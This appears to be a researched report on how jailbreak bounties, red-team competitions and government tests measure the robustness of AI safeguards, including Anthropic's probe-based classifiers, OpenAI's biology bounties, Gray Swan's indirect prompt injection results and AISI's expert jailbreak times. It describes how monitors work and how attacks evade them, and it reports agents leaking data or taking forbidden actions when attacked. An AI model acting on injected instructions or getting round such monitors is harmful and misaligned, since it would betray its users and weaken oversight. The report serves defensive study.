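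The bounty has since become a standing programme that covers only biological threats. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to its questions about them. Participants get free access to its most advanced model, guarded by the same classifiers as the public version. They can report a jailbreak at any time, so the programme can catch weaknesses that appear after a release, which a bounty lasting a few weeks would miss. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks for biological threats through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

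In May 2025, when the top reward was $26,000, Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed about 50 hours to earn it would make $520 an hour. Testers who find nothing are not paid, so if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the average would fall to $52 an hour, which may be too little to keep the best testers interested. Anthropic plans to watch for black-market sales of jailbreaks, and says it may raise its rewards if jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

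### The next-generation classifiers

The original classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, so they could miss a dangerous exchange in which each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", a single classifier that checks the answer alongside the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced.

Anthropic then reduced the compute its classifiers needed by running them in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first classifier can flag exchanges readily without annoying users, because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the second classifier.

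The final version replaces that lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes internally and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Since Claude has to compute these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic illustrates this with Google's open Gemma models, for which a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

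In training, Anthropic averages the probe's readings over 16 tokens so that a single odd word can't get a harmless answer flagged. It also gives most weight to the parts of an answer that the probe rates as most likely to be harmful. Without this weighting, the probe would be trained to rate the opening of a harmful answer as suspicious even when the same words could begin a harmless one.

The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination catches more attacks than either does alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. When Anthropic ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

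The table shows how bounty hunters did against each version. It lists compute relative to the separate classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counts a jailbreak as universal if it produced all eight answers at half detail or better.

| Classifiers and model | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Queries refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
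| Separate input and output classifiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers, Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | Not stated; none at full detail | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

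The clearest improvement is in how much extra computing power the classifiers need. The classifiers of early 2025 added 23.7% to the computing power a model needed, while Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4's traffic. That is low enough for a developer to leave the defence switched on for everyone.

Anthropic also claims that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05% with the new system. The separate classifiers in the table had already cut the rate to 0.073%, so the new system improved on them by about a third. It refused slightly more harmless queries than the two versions in between.

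The evidence on robustness is encouraging but more limited. Testers made 198,000 queries to the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate for the separate classifiers, that many queries would have exposed about four. With numbers this small, luck could explain much of the difference.

Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, which should have made their work easier. It raised the reward for universal jailbreaks to a maximum of $35,000 and cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions. Testers may have reported fewer of these partial attacks partly because the reward was lower, though an attack that gets six answers out of eight still counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

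The search times also don't show that the new system takes longer to break. Its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which Anthropic describes as the longest minimum time of any system it tested. But with only one vulnerability found, the minimum is also the average, and the two-stage system's average was slightly higher, at 33 hours.

People outside the bounty have done better than those in it. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that expert testers, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although no bounty hunter had managed one at full detail. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers from the United States and Britain had also used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. A bounty that ends without a winner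 therefore doesn't show that a better-equipped team would have failed.

### What Anthropic hasn't published

Apart from the separate tests of Claude Fable 5, searches found no bounty results for Anthropic's newest models (Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5), although the standing programme is meant to cover the company's latest model. The searches may have missed some results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports in its summary that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The second finding comes from a discussion of cyberattacks, so it isn't a result for the biology bounty. It also doesn't rule out that someone had found a less severe jailbreak.

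The older results have gaps too. Anthropic hasn't said how many people tested each of the four systems in the table, and it gives total hours only for the newest. For the two-stage system, it reports that no attack got all eight answers in detail similar to an unrestricted model's. It doesn't say whether any got all eight at half that detail, the standard it uses for the other three systems. It also doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks the outside experts found, or how long they took.

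I also found no running count of the standing programme's reports, payments or successful jailbreaks. Participants can't publish these figures, because Anthropic lets them reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to discuss a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic could publish the number of successes and the hours they took, as it did for the February 2025 demo, without revealing a working attack.

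## What have OpenAI's bounties and open competitions reported?

OpenAI has opened four bounties since July 2025 for universal jailbreaks on biology, and searches found no published result for any of them. Open competitions have reported much more. In one that Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and got all 22 models to break their rules. But that competition mostly tested whether AI agents would leak data or take forbidden actions, so its results can't substitute for the missing results from OpenAI's bounties.

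### OpenAI's biology bounties

The first bounty covered ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI testing, security, or chemical and biological risk to apply with a short record of their work and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited testers it had already vetted. It used much the same terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, then replaced the one-off contests with a standing programme in July 2026.

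| Target | Testing period | Questions | Top reward | Second prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | 10, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5, on biology | $25,000, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | None |
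| Standing programme, starting with GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, with no end date | Not stated | $50,000 | None |

In the first three programmes, a single prompt had to get the model to answer every question from a clean chat. For the standing programme, OpenAI asks for a universal jailbreak that defeats a "predefined biosafety challenge" but doesn't publish the pass mark. In all four, OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes and requires a confidentiality agreement. In the first three, that agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications with the company.

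From GPT-5 onwards, OpenAI also required that the jailbreak not trigger moderation. This makes the contest harder, but it is also realistic, because OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that its monitoring flags. A criminal who triggered moderation while getting the first answer might lose access before asking for the fifth.

The GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app, so a prompt that worked in ChatGPT but not in Codex would have earned nothing. OpenAI's enforcement varies between products, so even a published result for Codex wouldn't have shown how well the model was protected elsewhere.

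None of these contests gives a time from release to jailbreak that can be compared with the public claims. Testing of GPT-5 began 40 days after its release, and three security firms had already announced jailbreaks by then. Their results, such as instructions for a Molotov cocktail, wouldn't have won the bounty, which required getting the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry.

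### What an unreported bounty can tell an outsider

OpenAI hasn't said how many people it accepted, how long they worked, how many reports they filed or whether it paid anyone. Searches turned up no accounts from participants either, but the confidentiality agreement makes that likely whether or not anyone won.

The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day the standing programme opened, gives no bounty results but describes other outside testing. Four private testing organisations had access from 3 June 2026 and focused on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found, but it does not give the number of findings. In late October, OpenAI's bounty announcement listed no results and no model newer than GPT-5.6, although GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. OpenAI had promised to tell its researchers about changes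 in scope, so it may have added Astra to the programme without announcing it publicly.

What an outsider can infer from this silence depends on how likely OpenAI was to announce each result. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bounty is equally likely to end with or without a winner, and that OpenAI would announce a winner 10% of the time and the lack of one 50% of the time. After hearing nothing, an outsider should raise the chance that somebody won from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. If OpenAI never announces either result, the chance stays at 50%.

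OpenAI looks closer to the second case. It has kept quiet about the results of four bounties in a row, and it does disclose some bad results. In the same system card, it reported that government testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of their work. So its silence is poor evidence of whether the biology safeguards held or failed. Anthropic was also silent when its May 2025 bounty ended, though that bounty had probably produced four universal jailbreaks. Even a statement that nobody had won would mean little without the number of active testers, their estimated hours and the highest number of questions anyone got answered.

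People outside the private programme have little financial incentive to report jailbreaks to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes a separate public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks an agent. OpenAI requires such a hijacking to work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks from this bounty and directs researchers to its occasional private campaigns instead.

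### Does a higher reward mean a harder target?

OpenAI gave no reason for raising the prize from $25,000 to $50,000. It might have done so because nobody was winning, which could mean that its models had become harder to jailbreak. But OpenAI's own figures don't show that the biology safeguards had become stronger.

The clearest problem is that OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 as well as for the new model, so the increase didn't depend on there being a new target. Testers had been working on GPT-5.5 for ten weeks by then and had 18 days left. OpenAI may have learned during those weeks that the task was harder than it had thought.

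The increase might mean that nobody had yet won the GPT-5.5 prize, since OpenAI had originally promised it only to the first person to succeed. But the July announcement offers the money for "a universal jailbreak" and doesn't say it must be the first, so OpenAI may have started paying for more than one.

GPT-5.6's refusal training on biology did not look stronger than GPT-5.5's either. In OpenAI's tests without the surrounding classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family, responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, down from 8.3%. OpenAI found that the monitor that reads suspicious conversations performed about as well as before. OpenAI had also added classifiers that read Sol's internal activity, and it called the whole set of safeguards its most robust yet. The complete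 system may therefore have been harder to jailbreak, but the published biology figures don't establish that.

A tester deciding whether to take part will consider the chance of winning as well as the prize. Suppose someone expects 100 hours of work to give them a one-in-four chance of $25,000, an average of $62.50 an hour. If stronger safeguards halve that chance, OpenAI has to offer $50,000 to keep the average the same. The same is true if the chance halves because twice as many rivals are chasing a single prize, so an outsider who sees only the prize can't tell which happened.

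Competition for testers is another plausible explanation for the increase. Anthropic was offering up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak on biology, so OpenAI's rate went from $10,000 below Anthropic's to $15,000 above it. Only a limited number of people know enough about both jailbreaking and biology, and some may want extra money for accepting a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI hasn't published the number of applicants, so outsiders can't check whether it had too few.

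Higher stakes could also justify paying more. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* connects the increase to the growing importance of safety as models become more capable, though this is NDTV's interpretation. OpenAI also raised the top reward in its bounty for ordinary software flaws, to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, links that rise to growing worry about AI attacks. The software reward is more than three times the $50,000 biology reward, but it reflects the harm a serious flaw could do, such as exposing customers' data, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's software is three times harder to break than its biology safeguards.

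Rewards can also stay the same while the task changes, so their size is not a reliable measure of difficulty. OpenAI offered $25,000 for getting GPT-5 to answer ten questions, then the same amount for getting GPT-5.5 to answer five in a different product.

### The Gray Swan agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), published by Gray Swan and its partners, gives the kind of figures that OpenAI's bounties lack. It reports the results of an open competition they ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases, email and web browsers. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, and prizes totalled $171,800.

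Participants attacked agents in 44 simulated settings. In one, a medical assistant had to keep one patient's records from another. Other agents had to refuse to produce scams or malicious code, avoid forbidden actions such as illegal purchases, or stick to their instructions when someone tried to give them a harmful goal. Gray Swan released the tasks in four weekly waves and hid the models' names so participants couldn't pick one they already knew to be weak.

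An automated judge gave quick verdicts, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK institute. The organisers paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first. Paying for quantity gave participants a reason to repeat successful attacks, so many of the more than 62,000 successes were probably variations on the same idea.

About 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The organisers' main measure is higher, at 12.7%, because they divided successes by user sessions, which could each include several attempts. Neither figure is the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds. Participants managed every type of violation they tried on every model, although Claude models were the most robust overall.

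The success rate depended heavily on where the attack came from. In a direct attack, the user types the malicious request. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be the victim.

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
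| Adopting a harmful goal | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Participants in OpenAI's biology bounties try to produce prohibited content through direct attacks, which was among the hardest combinations in the competition. The comparison is still loose, because the competition's prohibited content included scams and copyrighted text, and OpenAI applies extra monitoring to its biology answers. The successful attacks on all 22 models therefore don't imply that any of them would have answered all ten of OpenAI's questions.

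### How well attacks carried over to other models

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt at each forbidden behaviour, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked on close to 100% of behaviours for most models.

Repetition explains much of that jump. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of working at least once in ten independent attempts. A small failure rate can therefore be a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of emails. But the organisers had kept only attacks that worked, and filtered them with a stricter judge, so these rates apply to an attacker who starts with a very good collection of attacks.

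That collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which had been in the competition. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat weaker ones too. Models from the same developer often shared weaknesses, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did with GPT-4.5. An attacker can therefore prepare much of an attack on a new model before its release by practising on its predecessor.

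Some attacks also worked on many behaviours. The organisers called a group of very similar attacks universal if it worked on at least five behaviours and two models. One of these succeeded on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Those rates are worrying for a single reusable attack, but they would have missed FAR.AI's 75% threshold and fallen well short of OpenAI's first three bounties, which required success on all questions.

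### Are more capable models harder to attack?

In the competition, a model's intelligence was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' GPQA scores with how often the competition's selected attacks succeeded against them, and found an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.097.

That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. If the comparison covers the 19 models in the follow-up test, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in five. The data are also consistent with a stronger relationship. All the models were fairly capable, and a narrow range of ability makes any effect harder to detect.

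Comparisons between individual models also suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o and did much better on capability tests, but it was not comparably better at resisting attacks. More reasoning time helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

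The institute says robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. This fits the evidence better than the idea that more intelligent models are inherently more secure. The weak correlation between capability and robustness is therefore no reason to expect defences to stay weak. If a developer put more effort into safeguards for each new model, its newer models would be both more capable and more robust.

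### Competitions in 2026

Gray Swan has since run a recurring competition on indirect prompt injection, built with the UK institute, a US government centre and several developers. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran in late 2025 and then five times between the first quarter of 2026 and August. Participants try to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or spend money without permission.

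OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how two of the company's models handled 1,810 selected attacks from the competitions of early 2026. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on.

This comparison is better than most because both models faced the same attacks and OpenAI released them only two months apart. If every attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, those figures would imply success rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. At Astra's rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is probably lower, since some scenarios are much harder than others and further attempts at the hardest ones may achieve little.

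The test also used attacks that people had devised months before Astra's release. OpenAI specifically trained Astra to resist prompt injection, but people who could study its responses and devise new attacks might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

In November 2026, Gray Swan was running a three-week public bounty that comes closer to testing this. Participants attack agents in the software that developers deploy, rather than in a simulation. Reflection, the company behind Beam, co-sponsors the bounty and calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. No results were available when Reflection published its report.

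## Do expert testers need longer than they used to?

Expert testers needed far longer to jailbreak some models for biological misuse in 2025 than they had for others released only months earlier. The clearest evidence is a comparison of two leading models, released six months apart, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute's (AISI's) testers took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The record for cyberattacks is shorter and shows no clear rise in the time needed. AISI jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours in spring 2026 and repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours, before its release that July.

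### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a developer's policies forbid. In each of these two tests, an expert had to find one attack that made the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests about biology. AISI doesn't publish the requests or the exact pass mark. It says the two attacks performed similarly, so the first test's shorter time isn't explained by the tester settling for a weaker jailbreak.

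The first test was quick because a publicly known technique worked, but the tester had to develop a new one for the second model. An attacker who could only copy published techniques would therefore have had a much better chance against the first model. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these as techniques that work across a range of harmful categories. Under the full report's definition, they need only work across a range of malicious requests, which could all concern one topic, as they did in the ten-minute and seven-hour tests. So AISI's finding doesn't mean that it found a single technique for each model that unlocked every forbidden topic.

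A compliant answer also isn't necessarily dangerous. AISI cautions that its measure for these two tests doesn't capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. Elsewhere in the report, AISI says its universal jailbreaks extract information nearly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards, but it publishes no scores to support this.

The "40 times" figure also rests on one search per model, and luck affects how long a search takes. If we assume, as a rough guide, that every minute of searching has the same chance of success, two equally strong defences would produce a gap of 42 times or more, in the expected direction, in about one pair of tests in 43. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the same assumption gives a 90% interval for the true difference of roughly 2 to 800 times, so the tests are much better evidence that the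 second model was harder to jailbreak than of how much harder it was.

AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress, so the gap is likely to be larger than usual. It doesn't name the models or say whether the same company built both. If different companies did, some of the gap may reflect a lasting difference between them. Davies says the latest models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours. If a similar tenfold difference separated these two companies, only about a fourfold improvement would be left to attribute to the six months between the models.

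However, Davies says that AISI's testers have developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, so the gap may understate the improvement in defences. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation can reduce the hours an expert spends on a jailbreak even if the defence stays the same.

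### Where the defences are still weak

Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some of the most recent models in AISI's report, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others. AISI attributes most of this difference to how much each company had invested in building and testing its defences. Companies also choose which of their models get the strongest safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave classifiers that read the model's internal activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, but not to Luna, the smallest model in the family.

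How long a jailbreak takes can depend as much on the topic as on the company. Davies's team took about thirty times as long to jailbreak one model for biology as for other kinds of harm. One reason is that developers often build a monitor for a single kind of misuse, which leaves other topics protected only by the model's refusal training. Another is that some topics have fewer legitimate uses, so a developer can block more requests without annoying honest users.

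Dangerous cybersecurity requests can be hard to tell apart from harmless ones, because a defender looking for flaws in software does much the same work as a criminal. OpenAI allows GPT-5.6 to help with many such tasks. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber cases. The gap is consistent with dangerous cyber requests being harder to identify, although the two sets of examples may not have been equally difficult.

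AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, although they refused others in the same category. The hours needed for a universal jailbreak therefore don't show how long it would take to get one particular answer.

AISI found much less progress on open-weight models, which people can download, such as GPT-OSS. Attackers can disable both the refusal training and any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts broke these models much faster than well-defended closed ones, though they broke some poorly defended closed models about as quickly. Companies can also create new weaknesses in a closed model by letting customers train it further or use it without some of its safeguards.

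One possible defence for open-weight models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it.

### Why AISI credits effort over intelligence

Davies recalls that when he started, some people expected smarter models to understand what an attacker was doing and refuse to help. His team hasn't found this to be the main source of improvement. AISI instead credits the developers' effort, which is consistent with the weak link between capability and robustness in the Gray Swan competition.

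The best evidence for this view is the thirtyfold difference between topics. The tests used the same model, so its general intelligence can't explain why biology took five hours and other topics ten minutes. Biology may be easier to defend, which could explain part of the gap, but developers had also concentrated their work on it. AISI links the improvement to measures including new kinds of refusal training, real-time monitors and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers report.

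Greater capability can even make an AI product less secure. If a developer improves the model but not its monitor, an attacker may be able to disguise a request in a way that the model can interpret but the monitor can't detect.

AISI's explanation is harder to check across companies, because AISI publishes no figures for what each one spent, and companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford larger safety teams. The explanation is a judgement by people who have worked closely with the developers, supported by a few striking comparisons.

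### Tests of named models

AISI's trends report doesn't name the models, but later posts and OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) identify some of them. The table shows what is known about each test. A dash means the sources cited here don't give the information, although the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Testers | Domain | Access | Expert time | Result |
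|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unnamed model, 2024–25 | AISI | Biology | — | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a public technique |
| Second unnamed model, released six months later | AISI | Biology | — | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new technique |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | AISI | — | — | — | A number of attacks |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | AISI | Cyber | — | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
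| GPT-5.6 Sol, before July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, exact policies and live classifier results | Often "within hours" | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6, from June 2026 | Four private organisations | Cyber and biology | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier results | — | Unstated number of findings |
| GPT-6 Astra, before September 2026 | Four private organisations | Cyber; others not specified | Feedback on what each stage blocked | — | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |

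For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, Davies says only that his team worked with OpenAI to find and fix a number of attacks. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, says that AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports and that OpenAI used AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure improvements to its monitoring. It doesn't separate these findings by model or say how long each took.

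AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

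Six hours is close to the time AISI's experts had needed to jailbreak the better-defended models of 2025 on biology. If the "other harmful categories" that took Davies's team ten minutes included cyberattacks, OpenAI may have greatly strengthened its defences against cyber misuse by the following spring. But Davies doesn't list those categories or name the model, so this is only a possibility.

OpenAI and AISI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact, as measured by public benchmarks, whereas some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

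OpenAI's defence relies partly on the length of these tasks. The company argues that a serious cyberattack requires dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort would rise rapidly for an attacker who needed a fresh jailbreak for each one. A universal jailbreak that works throughout a task removes that obstacle.

OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models. This is consistent with AISI's experts getting through in hours, because a system may stop far more ordinary misuse without becoming ten times harder for a specialist to beat. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

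OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, with less success than AISI, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken Sol completed 83% of the tasks, almost the same as Sol without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it completed 10%, and after further repairs it completed none. OpenAI gives no such completion rate for AISI's jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how often the safeguards still interrupted them.

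### Did AISI's access make Sol look weaker than it was?

AISI had grey-box access to Sol, meaning that it could see some of the system's internal workings. It could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether an exchange is harmful, knew the exact wording of the policies, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI stresses that real attackers wouldn't have this information, which suggests that they would need longer than AISI did.

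Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers a few weeks after the launch, instead cite the result as evidence that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models. They don't discuss the testers' extra access, but OpenAI's objection weakens their conclusion less than it would weaken a claim about speed. The access helped AISI find the jailbreaks, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it was needed to use them. A member of the public who had obtained one before OpenAI fixed it could have tried the same prompts.

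The objection is much stronger for the hours. An ordinary user whose request fails may not know whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it, and has to guess what to change. Failed attempts can also get an outsider banned, while AISI could learn from its failures without that risk.

Nobody appears to have measured how much AISI's access speeds up the search. Suppose that AISI needed five hours and that its access made the search 20 times faster. An equally skilled outsider would need 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. That would put off most hobbyists, but a criminal group or a foreign government could easily spend that long. A fair test would give one team AISI's access and an equally skilled team an ordinary account, and compare how long each took.

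The difference in access also makes it risky to compare Sol with GPT-5.5. The published accounts of the GPT-5.5 test don't include what information AISI had. If it had less than in the Sol test, Sol may have been considerably harder to jailbreak even though the times were similar. AISI notes in its trends report that it sometimes tests models before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's, so the same uncertainty affects its earlier results.

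Giving expert testers generous access is still sensible for a developer preparing a launch, because the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible while there is time to fix them. That access makes the result a poor estimate of how long the public would need, though it does indicate what a better-informed or more patient attacker might eventually find.

### GPT-6 Astra and the newest models

The private testers' results look better for Astra than for GPT-5.6. All four organisations that tested Astra had some grey-box access, and OpenAI says none found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Those that tested GPT-5.6 made an undisclosed number of findings.

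Astra's testers may have had less help, though. GPT-5.6's testers could read the monitor's reasoning, which OpenAI called unprecedented access. For Astra, OpenAI mentions only feedback on what was blocked at different stages. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours Astra's testers worked, so we can't use the absence of a serious jailbreak to estimate the minimum time one would take.

The criteria had changed as well. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first checked whether an attack produced forbidden answers to several test questions, then tried it on longer tasks. For Astra, it checked how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. The cyber version of this check used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's code into working exploits. A jailbreak that got forbidden answers but left Astra too impaired to write an exploit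 might not have counted.

OpenAI's own testers, who had privileged access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that made Astra help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. Jailbreaks reported for earlier models did not produce a qualifying exploit.

There is stronger evidence that Astra's refusal training improved. OpenAI tested several models, without their classifiers, on a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to jailbreak earlier versions of GPT. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cyber attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0%. For the most severe biology attacks, the figures were 98.2% and 10.3%. The comparison is unfair to Sol, because the prompts were designed to beat OpenAI's earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't just learned to recognise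 them all.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These tests measure how well the safeguards tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology, but they don't measure how long an expert would need to get past them.

OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing doesn't mention AISI. AISI published a post about Astra on 28 September, but it covered unauthorised attacks the model carried out in simulations, not attempts to jailbreak it. As of 26 October, AISI's blog listed no post devoted to testing the safeguards of Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 5.5, and no second edition of the trends report. AISI has run a short test of Claude Fable 5, and it may have tested the other three models too, since it has historically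 shared most of its results privately with governments and companies.

A test of GPT-6 Sol would be especially informative because it has the same set of safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol but stronger refusal training. OpenAI released this cheaper relative of Astra on 22 September, and it resisted 79.8% of the cyber attacks in OpenAI's fixed set. If AISI had the same access as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference in the hours its testers needed would give a rough idea of how much the stronger refusal training adds.

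## What does it cost to break different models with the same attacks?

In July 2026, FAR.AI's testers spent an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak they found for Grok 4.5, and about $278 per universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran the same attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found none. Most bounties and government tests cover one company's model under their own rules, so FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard shows the differences between companies more clearly. Its ranking is more reliable than its dollar figures, which vary a lot depending on how they are calculated.

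### A fixed pool of attacks

Timm and colleagues began with 67 types of technique, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. Software can combine these into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose by hand. They left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's answers.

To save money, they tested in three rounds. An attack first had to get answers to at least four of eight questions in a domain, then to at least half of 24 new ones. They then tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 questions, and required answers to at least 75%. The early rounds probably discarded few good attacks. If each question is independent, an attack that works on 75% of questions has less than a 3% chance of failing the first round.

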